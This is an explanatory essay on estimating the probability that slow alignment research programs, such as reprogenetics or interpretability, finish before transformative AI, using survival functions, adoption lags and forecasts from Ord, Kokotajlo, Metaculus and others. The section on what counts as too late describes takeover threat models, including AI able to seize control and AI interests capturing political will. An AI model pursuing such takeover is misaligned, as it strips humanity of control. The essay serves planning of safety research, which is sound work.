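# Estimating whether an alignment research program will be finished before transformative AI arrives

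## The question and the terms it needs

Alignment research is the study of how to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend. Some of this work produces usable results within months, but some may take a decade or more, and AI capable enough to change the world drastically may arrive before then. Nobody knows either date, but we can assign probabilities to both and use them to estimate the chance that the research is finished first.

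The question matters when funders decide what to support. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, according to the notes to the Doom Debates podcast episode *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). He wants to speed up reprogenetics, the selection or editing of genes before birth, so that some children grow up far more intelligent and can later work on problems that defeat today's researchers, including alignment. He says funders have told him several times that they don't want to pay for this because artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming too soon for it to matter. He uses "AGI" for a system that would probably take over the world soon after somebody built it. He replies that funders need to put a number on "too soon". A coherent funder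 might mean a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years, and then it matters a lot whether the right figure is 90% or 40%.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a project will deliver in exactly 20 years and will be worth nothing if AGI arrives first. A funder who sees a 90% chance of AGI arriving by then should give the project a 10% chance of mattering. A funder who sees a 40% chance should give it 60%, which is six times as high. But the reply does not show that the funders are wrong. Someone who holds the 90% view has good reason to discount the project tenfold, and Benson-Tilsen accepts most of this. In his *FAQ* (2026) on whether AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics to help, he states the objection that even if a cohort of brilliant children were born today, they would still be growing up, or have barely begun to contribute, when AGI arrived. He grants that reprogenetics is almost useless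 if AGI comes within 15 years. In his funding application on Manifund, *Human intelligence amplification Berkeley Genomics Project* (2025), he likewise gives substantial probability both to AGI coming too soon and to it not doing so.

He rejects the step from "probably too late" to "not worth funding", as does Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord estimates that the risk of AI getting there first might reduce the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even half. He points out that a project with ten times the impact of its rivals would still be worth much more than they are after such a loss. A longer project would lose more of its value, and whether it is still worth funding depends on how much.

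### Why some programs are slow

In this report, an alignment research program is a sustained line of research meant to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend. The slow programs vary widely, as three examples show. Researchers in foundational theory try to work out how a mind that can inspect and change itself could keep its goals stable. Their field includes older work on decision theory and self-modifying agents, led by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which a participant in the discussion of *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* thinks most alignment researchers now neglect. Full reverse-engineering of neural networks would let people see from a model's internals what it computes and why. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged speed so that this field would "mature in time to matter". Human intelligence amplification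 would raise the ability of the people who do the research, through reprogenetics or treatments for adults.

More money does not shorten such programs in proportion, because some steps have to wait for others. Ord calls this serial depth and compares it to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the structure of the one below. Reprogenetics has the most obvious wait, because the children need 15 to 20 years to grow up after the biology works. Treatments for adults may not be faster. Benson-Tilsen argues in the *FAQ* that nobody has a method with strong reasons behind it, and that each experiment on an adult brain would take at least months and more likely years, so a long series of them would take decades. He would change his mind for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which could run several investigations at once. His estimate is one advocate's judgement,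 in a text he describes as a collection of arguments in one direction.

Serial depth comes from Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, in which he first set out the wider problem. He wanted to know when, over the coming decades, an hour of work against threats to humanity's survival would do the most good. He wrote that people are nearsighted about time, which favours waiting, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell which work will be relevant to it. The reasons he gave for starting early were the gains from correcting course, building lasting skills and recruiting other people, as well as serial depth. He was least sure about serial depth, and the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

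The expert survey Ord cited gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers, so he assumed most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Given that much time, he thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. A shorter forecast weakens this case for waiting for any program with many serial steps, because the program needs the years it would spend waiting for a clearer view. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen concluded that some people should work on what would help if AGI comes within 10 years, and others on what would help if it takes 20 or 50.

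### Probabilities over years

The calculation depends on two quantities. The completion time, X, is the number of years from now until the program's result is ready for use. The arrival time, T, is the number of years from now until the AI event after which the result can no longer help. The program succeeds if X is less than T, and the in-time probability is the probability that it succeeds.

In this example, a program needs 16 research-years, where a research-year is the progress it makes in one calendar year at today's speed. The median time until transformative AI arrives is 8 years. These figures keep the arithmetic easy and are not forecasts. The example also assumes, for now, that the program takes exactly 16 calendar years, that unfinished work is worth nothing, and that the chance of arrival is the same in every year that begins before transformative AI has arrived. The table follows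 from the 8-year median and this constant yearly chance.

| Year from now | Chance that arrival falls in this year | Chance of arrival by the end of this year | Chance of no arrival by the end of this year | Chance of arrival in this year, if it has not happened before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 29.3% | 70.7% | 8.3% |
| 8 | 4.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 8.3% |
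| 16 | 2.3% | 75.0% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| 18 | 1.9% | 79.0% | 21.0% | 8.3% |
| 24 | 1.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

The second column gives the density, which is how much of the total probability lies in each year. (In continuous time, the density is a rate per year, and integrating it over an interval gives a probability.) Adding the density over all years up to a given date gives the cumulative probability in the third column. The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here year 8. The fourth column gives the survival function, S(t), the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by year t. It equals one minus the cumulative probability, and under the table's assumptions it halves every eight years, so S(t) = 0.5^(t/8).

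The last column is the hazard rate, which is the chance of arrival in a given year if AI has not arrived before then. It equals the density for that year divided by the survival function at the start of the year. For year 16, that is 2.3% divided by 27.3%, or 8.3%. Density and hazard are easy to confuse. In this table the hazard is the same every year, and the density falls only because fewer possible futures reach each later year without AI. The constant hazard is a simplifying assumption, and a forecaster may well think that the real one rises or falls.

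The program needs 16 years of work, and the table's row for year 16 shows a one in four chance that it will finish before transformative AI arrives. A median arrival time of 8 years doesn't rule this out, because half of the probability falls after the median, and much of that half can fall long after it. The most probable year is also a poor guide for planning. In the table it is year 1, but the probability of arrival in that year is less than one in ten.

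The same terms make the exchange with the funders more precise. If the hazard is constant, a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years means a hazard of about 11% a year and a median of about 6 years. A 40% chance means about 2.5% a year and a median of about 27 years. The gap between the two views also widens with time in relative terms. The survival function at year 20 is 10% under the first forecast and 60% under the second, and at year 40 it is 1% and 36%. The slower the program, the more its value depends on which forecast is right, so a funder who dismisses the difference as a detail makes the biggest mistake with the slowest programs.

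*The benefit of intervening sooner* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) uses the density to estimate the value of finishing a plan earlier. Suppose a plan would prevent disaster if completed before AGI arrives, and someone finds a way to complete it n years sooner. The probability of preventing disaster rises by the probability that AGI arrives within those n years, because the earlier date changes the outcome only in those futures. If f is the density per year around that time, the gain is roughly f times n. In the table, the density near year 17 is about 2% a year, so finishing in year 16 instead of year 18 gains about 4 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the plan is certain to work, that disaster is certain without it, and that the plan's speed is independent of the date of AGI. Benson-Tilsen says these assumptions are simplifications and need not be realistic.

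### What counts as finished

A research program can be called finished at different stages. Theorists may regard their work as complete when they have proved a theorem, such as one stating the conditions under which a self-modifying agent keeps its goals, but that theorem may describe an idealised agent unlike any system anyone is building. Engineers would look for a method that they have tested on real models and found to work. Even then, the method protects people only if the companies that train the most powerful systems use it.

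These stages can be years apart, so two people may agree on every fact about a program and still give it different completion times. X, defined above as a result ready for use, corresponds to the tested method. It excludes the time developers then need to adopt the method, which needs its own entry. A theorem counts as completion only if a proof is the only thing users still need.

Human intelligence amplification shows how much the choice can matter. In *The benefit of intervening sooner*, Benson-Tilsen assumes that the amplified people have no chance of solving alignment for the first 20 years after a working method is invented, and he counts their research time only from then. A biologist could truthfully report the program finished when the method was invented, decades before it had any effect on AI.

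### What counts as too late

The arrival date needs the same care, because forecasters attach their dates to different events. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, Ord describes transformative AI as AI capable enough to bring dramatic changes to civilisation. His examples include systems that could take over from humanity if they were misaligned and systems that have doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because it is useful for planning. Most people would want their plans to produce results before it, and plans that mature afterwards are likely to be seriously disrupted. In the interview he calls it the deadline for alignment. That description fits the takeover example best, because a method for getting a system's goals right has to be in place before the system is able to seize control.

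An earlier candidate is the automation of AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) described a real possibility that AI would soon do a significant part of AI research and engineering. The remaining progress might then happen so fast that a slow program could run out of time before any system is able to take over. Ord describes five years of progress happening in one, and he worries that AI will speed up programming and capabilities work more than alignment. If AI sped up alignment research just as much, the program's most productive period would begin with automation, so the start of automation would be the wrong deadline. It is the more reasonable deadline for a program that AI cannot speed up, such as one that waits for children to grow up.

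The last useful moment may also come before any technical threshold. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that the date to plan around is the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk lose most of their power to do so. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it, rival developers are about to build their own, and there is no time left to convince them of the danger. In another, weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, the only powerful AI systems are persuasion tools, which have damaged public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

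Kokotajlo's examples are possibilities, and he gives no evidence on how likely they are. They also raise the question of whether a loss of political control is ever final. The essay *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* calls this kind of case a "soft" point of no return, in which people could still switch the AI systems off in theory, but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. One reader objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence today doesn't prove it will be absent later. The author replied that the term covers only cases in which AI interests have captured so much that no independent will to govern is left. That reply meets the objection, but it makes the date of a soft point of no return very hard to recognise for people living through it.

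The point of no return also depends on what a program hopes to do. A new training method is too late once developers can no longer be persuaded to retrain their systems, but a way of detecting deception in a finished model could still help after that. T therefore differs between programs, and a published AGI forecast is only a starting point for estimating it. For example, if a forecaster's median for AI that could take over is 8 years away, and the last chance to change course comes two years before such AI, the program's median for T is 6 years.

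### How an adoption lag moves the deadline

The adoption lag is the time between when a method has been tested and when developers use it routinely. Engineers have to adapt the method to larger systems than its inventors tested it on, managers have to accept its drawbacks, and a training run already under way may have to finish first. This example assumes a lag of two years, but a method that developers badly want might spread much faster.

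With a lag of L years, the program helps only if X + L is smaller than T. Equivalently, X must be smaller than T − L, so the researchers' effective deadline is L years before transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in year 17 and the lag is two years, a method ready in year 16 is too late, because it had to be ready before year 15. In the illustrative case, this lag lowers the in-time probability from S(16), which is 25%, to S(18), which is 21%.

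The number of percentage points lost to a two-year lag depends on the date. The slower program loses only four, which is consistent with a comment in the discussion *Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline* that moving one's median by two years changes the probability of AGI by any given date by only a few percent. For a quick program that needs only 4 years, the same lag lowers the in-time probability from 71% to 59%, nearly three times the loss in points, because AI is far more likely to arrive in years 5 and 6 than in years 17 and 18. Both programs lose the same proportion, about 16%, because with a constant hazard a two-year lag multiplies any in-time probability by the chance that AI does not arrive for two more years, which is 84% at the table's hazard.

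Long lags reduce the probability of finishing in time far more. Benson-Tilsen allows 20 years between a method of intelligence amplification and its first possible use on alignment. At the table's hazard, that lag would leave about 18% of the probability that the biology alone would be finished in time. At the hazard of 5% a year that he uses in his main example, it would leave about 36%.

Ord includes the lag in the total from the start. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact, from the first plan to the year or more after publication in which readers take it up. Since he sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, he keeps 80%, his S(5), of the value he would otherwise have expected from the book. This method is sound as long as it counts the lag only once. A planner who adds two years for adoption to the completion time, and also sets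 the deadline at the last date on which developers could begin to adopt a method, has counted the same two years twice. In the illustrative case, that mistake lowers the result from 21% to 18%.

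## A probability distribution for when AI arrives

To estimate the in-time probability, a planner needs the value of the survival function, S(t), for the year the program would finish. Forecasters usually publish only a median, perhaps a date on either side of it, and a description of the event. Before drawing a curve through those dates, the planner has to check that the forecast is about the right event and remove any conditions attached to it.

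### What forecasters published in 2026

Ord's forecast in the Forethought essay is for transformative AI as defined above. He gave the same figures in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, and added that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

Ord also reproduces a forecast by Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of early dates, of when AI will match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most probable year, but gives only a 27% chance that such AI will arrive by then.

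The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which Kokotajlo wrote with Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, covers an earlier milestone called Automated Coder. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median had moved more than a year earlier in three months, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again, and Halstead gave a 60% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. As of 2 October, the project had posted no newer update.

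Two larger groups expect very different dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. About 1,900 users have forecast when somebody will publicly announce the first general AI system. The table gives the Metaculus figures as of late October 2026.

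| Forecaster | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI that could take over and doubles the pace of progress | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years away |
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Kokotajlo (April) | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | |
| Lifland (April) | Automated Coder | mid-2030 | |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 | Middle 50%: 2039 to 2065 |
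| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | 2047 | |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | November 2030 | Middle 50%: March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Metaculus | First "weakly general" AI system | September 2027 | Middle 50%: September 2026 to November 2029 |

An 80% interval runs from the date by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival to the date by which they give a 90% chance. The middle 50% runs between the quartiles, which are the dates for 25% and 75%.

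Some prominent forecasts come without probabilities. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, forecast AGI for 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten years away. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). His change of mind is evidence from someone who sees unreleased systems, although he has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments take the subject seriously. A planner can't turn "2028 or 2029" into a survival function without knowing how much probability Hassabis assigns to later years.

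### Matching the event to the deadline

The wording of a forecasting question can change the answer by decades. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of the full automation of every occupation only by 2116. Both forecasts are now old, but the 69-year gap between them, for two such similar events, is a good reason to check how a question defines the event before using its forecast.

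The AGI milestone in the expert panel's forecast probably comes later than the deadline for most alignment programs. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour, and more than half the panel must agree that it exists. An AI system could become able to seize control before it met this definition, while it was still unreleased, too expensive to sell and poor at some occupations.

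Ord gives a reason this gap could be long. He compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who lacks practical experience, working relationships and other people's trust. Some of that experience takes calendar time to acquire, and running more copies can't speed it up, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet. He estimates that the lag between superintelligence and senior-level competence could be six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

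Automated Coder has the opposite problem, since it probably comes before AI could take over. It lies close to the automation of AI research, so it suits programs that AI cannot speed up. If a program's deadline is takeover, the planner has to add the time between the two events, which is very uncertain. Metaculus users give a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, with quartiles of about 8 and 117 months.

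When the gap is known, the planner can move every date by that amount. When it is uncertain, adding the medians usually gives a date that is too early. Suppose that coding automation has a median of 4 years, that going from there to AI capable of takeover also has a median of 4 years, and that each has a constant hazard. If the two waits are independent, the median for the total is 9.7 years, not 8, because either wait can be many years longer than its median but at most 4 years shorter. For more complicated cases, a computer can draw a random date from the forecast, add a random gap, repeat this many thousands of times and count how many of the sums fall after each year. If the point of no return comes before the forecast event, the computer subtracts the gap instead.

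### Removing the conditions

The panel's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the probability of arrival by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or roughly 40%. The same adjustment to the quartiles gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is about 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. A planner who treated 2050 as the unconditional median would place AGI about seven years earlier than the experts did.

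The multiplication is approximate because it combines the median answers to two questions. An expert who is nearly certain of AGI this century may also expect it sooner, and the published medians don't show how often the two go together. A planner who has the individual answers would do better to multiply each person's two answers first and then combine the results.

The AI Futures dates instead assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The AI Futures Project adopted this assumption for all its forecasts in August. Its supplementary materials had previously implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Kokotajlo's distribution in Ord's essay predates this clarification, so it may also leave out pauses.

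Ord lists forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" happen among the most common mistakes in this field. The AI Futures forecast is explicitly conditional on no pause, so it doesn't make this mistake, but a planner who ignores the condition would. A pause can only delay arrival, so a survival function that leaves out pauses is too low, and the planner has to adjust it for the probability of a pause. Forecasts of what will happen, presumably including Ord's, already allow for pauses, so adjusting them too would count pauses twice.

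Every forecast also goes out of date as time passes without the event. On Metaculus, the lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, but the question was still open a month later. About 27% of the crowd's probability was therefore on dates that had already gone by, perhaps because some users had not revised old entries. The correction is to divide the survival function by its value today:

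S(t, given no arrival by today) = S(t) / S(today)

Here S(today) is about 73%, so the corrected median is the date when the original survival function falls to half of that, about 36%. Interpolating between the published dates gives a date near November 2028, more than a year after the stated median. The adjustment matters even more for old forecasts. An earlier forecast on the same question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, had a median of 11 December 2026, when about 1,550 people had answered, compared with 1,800 today. By late October 2026, nearly half of that older forecast's probability lay on dates that had already passed.

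### Fitting a curve to a few dates

A median fixes only one point on the survival function. The Metaculus forecast for general AI has a median about 4 years away. If the hazard were constant, the survival function would halve every four years, which would put S(16) at about 6% and the upper quartile at year 8. The forecasters put the upper quartile at about year 10, so their probability is spread over more years than a constant hazard implies.

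A common choice for such dates is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of years follows the familiar bell curve. It never gives probability to dates in the past, and it can stretch far to the right. The median and the upper quartile are enough to fit its later half:

1. Take natural logarithms of the two dates. For 4 and 10 years they are 1.39 and 2.30, which are 0.92 apart.
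2. On a bell curve, the upper quartile lies 0.674 standard deviations above the median. Dividing 0.92 by 0.674 gives a standard deviation of 1.36.
3. Take the logarithm of the year in question. For year 16 it is 2.77, which is 1.39 above the median.
4. Dividing 1.39 by 1.36 shows that year 16 is 1.02 standard deviations above the median. The bell curve has about 15% of its probability beyond that point, so S(16) is about 15%.

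Including the upper quartile more than doubles the estimated probability that a 16-year program finishes in time, even though the median stays the same. The increase is large because year 16 is four times as far away as the median. Spread matters less near the median. Ord's median is 12 years away, and a constant hazard gives an S(16) of 40%, while a curve through his stated percentiles gives 43%.

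A log-normal curve can't match all three of Ord's dates, because it is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. His 10th percentile is 3 years, a quarter of his 12-year median, so the 90th should be four times the median, or 48 years, but his is 100. The simplest remedy is to use one standard deviation before the median and a larger one after it. The resulting curve gives a 21% chance of arrival within five years, close to Ord's own figure of about 1 in 5, which the fit didn't use.

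The same check on Kokotajlo's distribution shows a close fit for 2033 and 2037 but a poor one for 2029. The fit uses Ord's round figures of 1, 4 and 25 years for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. These add up to 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037, close to the fitted curve's 65% and 76%. For January 2029, however, the curve gives 40% instead of 28%, so it would be a poor guide for a two-year project. A program that needs 16 years depends on the later part of the curve, where the fit is good.

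A single log-normal curve with a median of 31 years matches the expert panel's probabilities to within about a percentage point at all four dates, including the 80% chance by 2100. The next table compares these fitted curves with the illustrative example. It counts years from the date of each forecast and uses each forecaster's own definition of the event.

| Forecast | S(8) | S(16) | S(24) |
|---|---|---|---|
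| Illustrative example, median of 8 years | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Kokotajlo | 31% | 17% | 11% |
| Metaculus, general AI | 30% | 15% | 9% |
| Ord | 65% | 43% | 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 90% | 74% | 60% |

The program that takes exactly 16 years has a 15% chance of finishing in time on one forecast and a 74% chance on another. The chances differ partly because the forecasts are for different events. AGI as the panel defines it is much harder to reach than AI that could take over.

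The choice of curve adds some uncertainty. A Weibull distribution, another standard curve for waiting times, can match the same Metaculus median and upper quartile. It gives a 14% chance that AI has not arrived by year 16, almost the same as the log-normal. By year 40 it gives 2%, while the log-normal gives over 4%. Few forecasters state dates that far out, so the year-40 figure depends on the planner's choice of curve.

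A planner can also build the curve from assumptions about what is still missing. Benson-Tilsen, whose own median in 2023 was around 2075, suggested starting from a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the time it takes to complete a fixed number of successive steps, each with the same constant hazard. Mixing several of them accounts for uncertainty about how many discoveries AGI still needs. He would then stretch the result to reflect how many people will be doing original AI research. He described his own probabilities as little better than guesses, and this method still requires a guess about the number of steps, but it makes that guess explicit, unlike a curve drawn through three dates.

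### Broad or narrow

Ord argues that everybody should hold a broad distribution, for two main reasons. First, well-informed people disagree by decades, so anyone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that some of their equals see the matter more clearly. These people also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence. Second, many of the experts are themselves very uncertain. When Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil predicted in 2023 when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, their medians were far apart but their distributions overlapped a great deal. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier.

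He also has reasons to expect delay. Companies increased computing power partly by spending more and by redirecting existing chip production to AI, and neither can continue indefinitely. The recent leaps in mathematics and coding came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, but most work can't be checked this way. To learn to run a café profitably by the same method, an AI would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first.

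Among prominent forecasters, Amodei has come closest to a narrow early forecast. In early 2025 he expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The best published case for early dates comes from the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now doubles the speed of software engineers at the leading companies. He expects the gain (the speed-up minus one) to double every five months, and Automated Coder to arrive when the speed-up reaches about 20 times. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put Automated Coder in mid-2028. If today's speed-up were only 1.04 times, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo considers possible, the same growth would still reach 20 times in the spring of 2030.

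Extrapolations from company revenue and from the length of coding tasks AI can complete give similar dates. The authors also compared events with their scenario *AI 2027* and found that real progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast. The agreement between these methods makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, the same few people chose the parameters for all of them, and they say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland looked at the simple model's results before he set his own figures for it. The agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

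Recent track records also favour earlier arrival. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both underestimated it. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months generally took six to 18 months. In the expert panel's own survey, for example, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

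This is a fair objection to Ord's first argument. If the people with later dates have repeatedly underestimated progress, they deserve less weight, and a planner should move probability towards the early years. How far to move it depends on whether these measurements show how much progress is still needed. Ord points out that AI keeps mastering benchmarks, and each time people find another layer of ability that it lacks. There may be one more layer or ten. Even if the trend in task length continues perfectly, nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI. AI Futures shares this doubt, which is one reason it now prefers to extrapolate the speed-up in coding.

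Their method also produces a long tail of late dates. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that its forecasters might become less confident if progress was slower than expected. They expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in later years, so a delay spreads the remaining probability over more years. Kokotajlo's expectation of an early arrival is therefore compatible with a one in ten chance that it takes more than 25 years.

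The estimated value of a slow program depends more on the probability that AI arrives late than on the median date. If "almost certainly no later than 2030" means 95%, a program that finishes in 2042 has at most a 5% chance of being in time. Kokotajlo's distribution gives it 17%, even though its median is 2030. A funder who uses the first forecast instead of Kokotajlo's therefore cuts the program's estimated value by more than two thirds. The evidence of rapid progress supports giving a high probability to the next few years, as both forecasts do. It does much less to justify giving later dates almost no probability, because the number of missing steps is still unknown.

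## A probability distribution for when the program finishes

So far the example has assumed that the program takes exactly 16 calendar years. Nobody can predict that precisely when research will finish, so the completion time, X, needs a probability distribution too. Which distribution fits depends on what delays the program, which may be a long sequence of steps, ignorance of how hard the problem is, or a shortage of people.

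### Stages that follow one another

The Erlang distribution, which Benson-Tilsen suggested for the discoveries AGI still needs, also suits a program whose stages have to follow one another. With n independent stages, each with a constant hazard and an average length of m years, the average total is n × m years, and the chance of finishing by year t is

P(X < t) = 1 − e^(−a) × (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(n−1)/(n−1)!), where a = t/m.

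Each program in this table takes 16 years on average.

| Stages | Finished by year 8 | Finished by year 16 | Finished by year 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stage of 16 years | 39% | 63% | 78% |
| 4 stages of 4 years | 14% | 57% | 85% |
| 16 stages of 1 year | 1% | 53% | 97% |

Splitting a program into more stages with the same average total length narrows the distribution, because long and short stages partly cancel out. That removes most of the chance of an early finish. The cancelling assumes that stage lengths are independent. If one problem, such as a shortage of good theorists, lengthens every stage, the total varies more. If all four stages always turn out equally long, the four-stage program has the same distribution as the one-stage program. Some stages also have a minimum length, such as the wait for children to grow up. It is better to add that wait as a fixed number of years and use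 the Erlang distribution only for the research before it.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, believes that serial time is the scarcest resource in alignment. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, which extra people can't speed up. If AGI is 26 years away, research that completes all 900 parallel years but brings AGI two years closer would guarantee failure, because only 24 years would remain for the 25-year pieces. Soares was arguing against researchers who justify work on AI capabilities by its benefits for alignment.

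He bases the claim on his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, where researchers often build a field around slightly wrong concepts and a new generation then learns enough from it to find better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, he doubts that any amount of talent could fit them into five years, and he considers even 25 years fast. He expects theoretical work on how minds and optimisation operate to be the most serial, but many people can observe the behaviour of existing AI models at the same time.

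The toy model gives a later expected finish date once the lengths are uncertain, because all four long pieces have to finish and the slowest one sets the date. If each piece has an even chance of being ready by year 25, and they are independent, the chance that all four are ready by then is about 6%.

Critics replied that his examples come from theoretical subjects, which are unusually serial, whereas engineers have divided their work well enough to greatly speed up technology in wartime. A defender answered that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that many engineers can help only after somebody has worked out what to build. Other critics doubted that a complete theory is necessary. They thought practical methods good enough for each generation of AI might suffice, as long as the methods stay ahead of the systems. Another objection was that planners may not be able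 to tell which work is serial until they see the results of the parallel work.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) why adding people speeds up work only to a point. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools can raise the limit. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let the engineers test many changes at once. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing and recombining their work.

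This supports Soares's claim that serial limits exist, but not his view of how severe they are. Trammell thinks shortages of researchers and equipment have usually held technology back more than limits on parallel work have, and says hardly anyone has studied how fast those limits rise. Ord found only short delays in the business examples he knew. The evidence therefore doesn't justify a general figure such as 25 years. A planner can still list the stages of a particular program and ask which have to wait for earlier ones.

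### Work of unknown size

Listing the stages is possible only when somebody knows roughly what they are. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes a model for problems so poorly understood that nobody knows even the order of magnitude of their difficulty. The model assumes that work on a problem achieves nothing until the total effort reaches the problem's difficulty, D, and that the problem is then completely solved. As a rough test, the model applies if no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 person-years, has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

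Someone this uncertain has a wide, smooth distribution on a logarithmic scale, and Cotton-Barratt approximates it with a flat one. If D lies somewhere between x and y, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Every doubling of total effort therefore adds the same amount to the chance of success. Suppose a program might need anything from 1,000 to 10 million person-years. Each doubling then adds about 7.5 percentage points. If researchers have already spent 10,000 person-years without success, the planner removes the part of the range below 10,000 and rescales the rest. The remaining range covers three tenfold increases, so each doubling now adds 10 points. Each extra person-year adds less as the total grows, because it is a smaller fraction of a doubling.

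To convert effort into dates, the planner needs to know how fast the work is growing. Suppose researchers do 2,500 person-years of work a year. If that rate stays constant, the total reaches 50,000 person-years after 16 years, and the chance of success by then is 23%. If the rate grows 25% a year, compounded continuously, the chance by year 16 is 58%. The total then also grows exponentially, so each calendar year adds the same 3.6 percentage points until the total reaches the top of the range. But this growth would be extraordinary, since the field would need about 136,000 full-time researchers by year 16.

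The flat approximation can fail at either end of the range. If a program includes a large, predictable task as well as an unknown one, it cannot finish before the predictable task is done. If a slow but reliable method exists, the difficulty cannot be much greater than the effort that method requires. Cotton-Barratt also discusses the Pareto distribution, which gives the next unit of effort a success chance of α/z, where α is a constant that the planner has to estimate. If work grows exponentially, the chance of completion per year is then constant. The Pareto distribution also implies some chance of success at any moment, even when researchers can see that they are nowhere near a solution.

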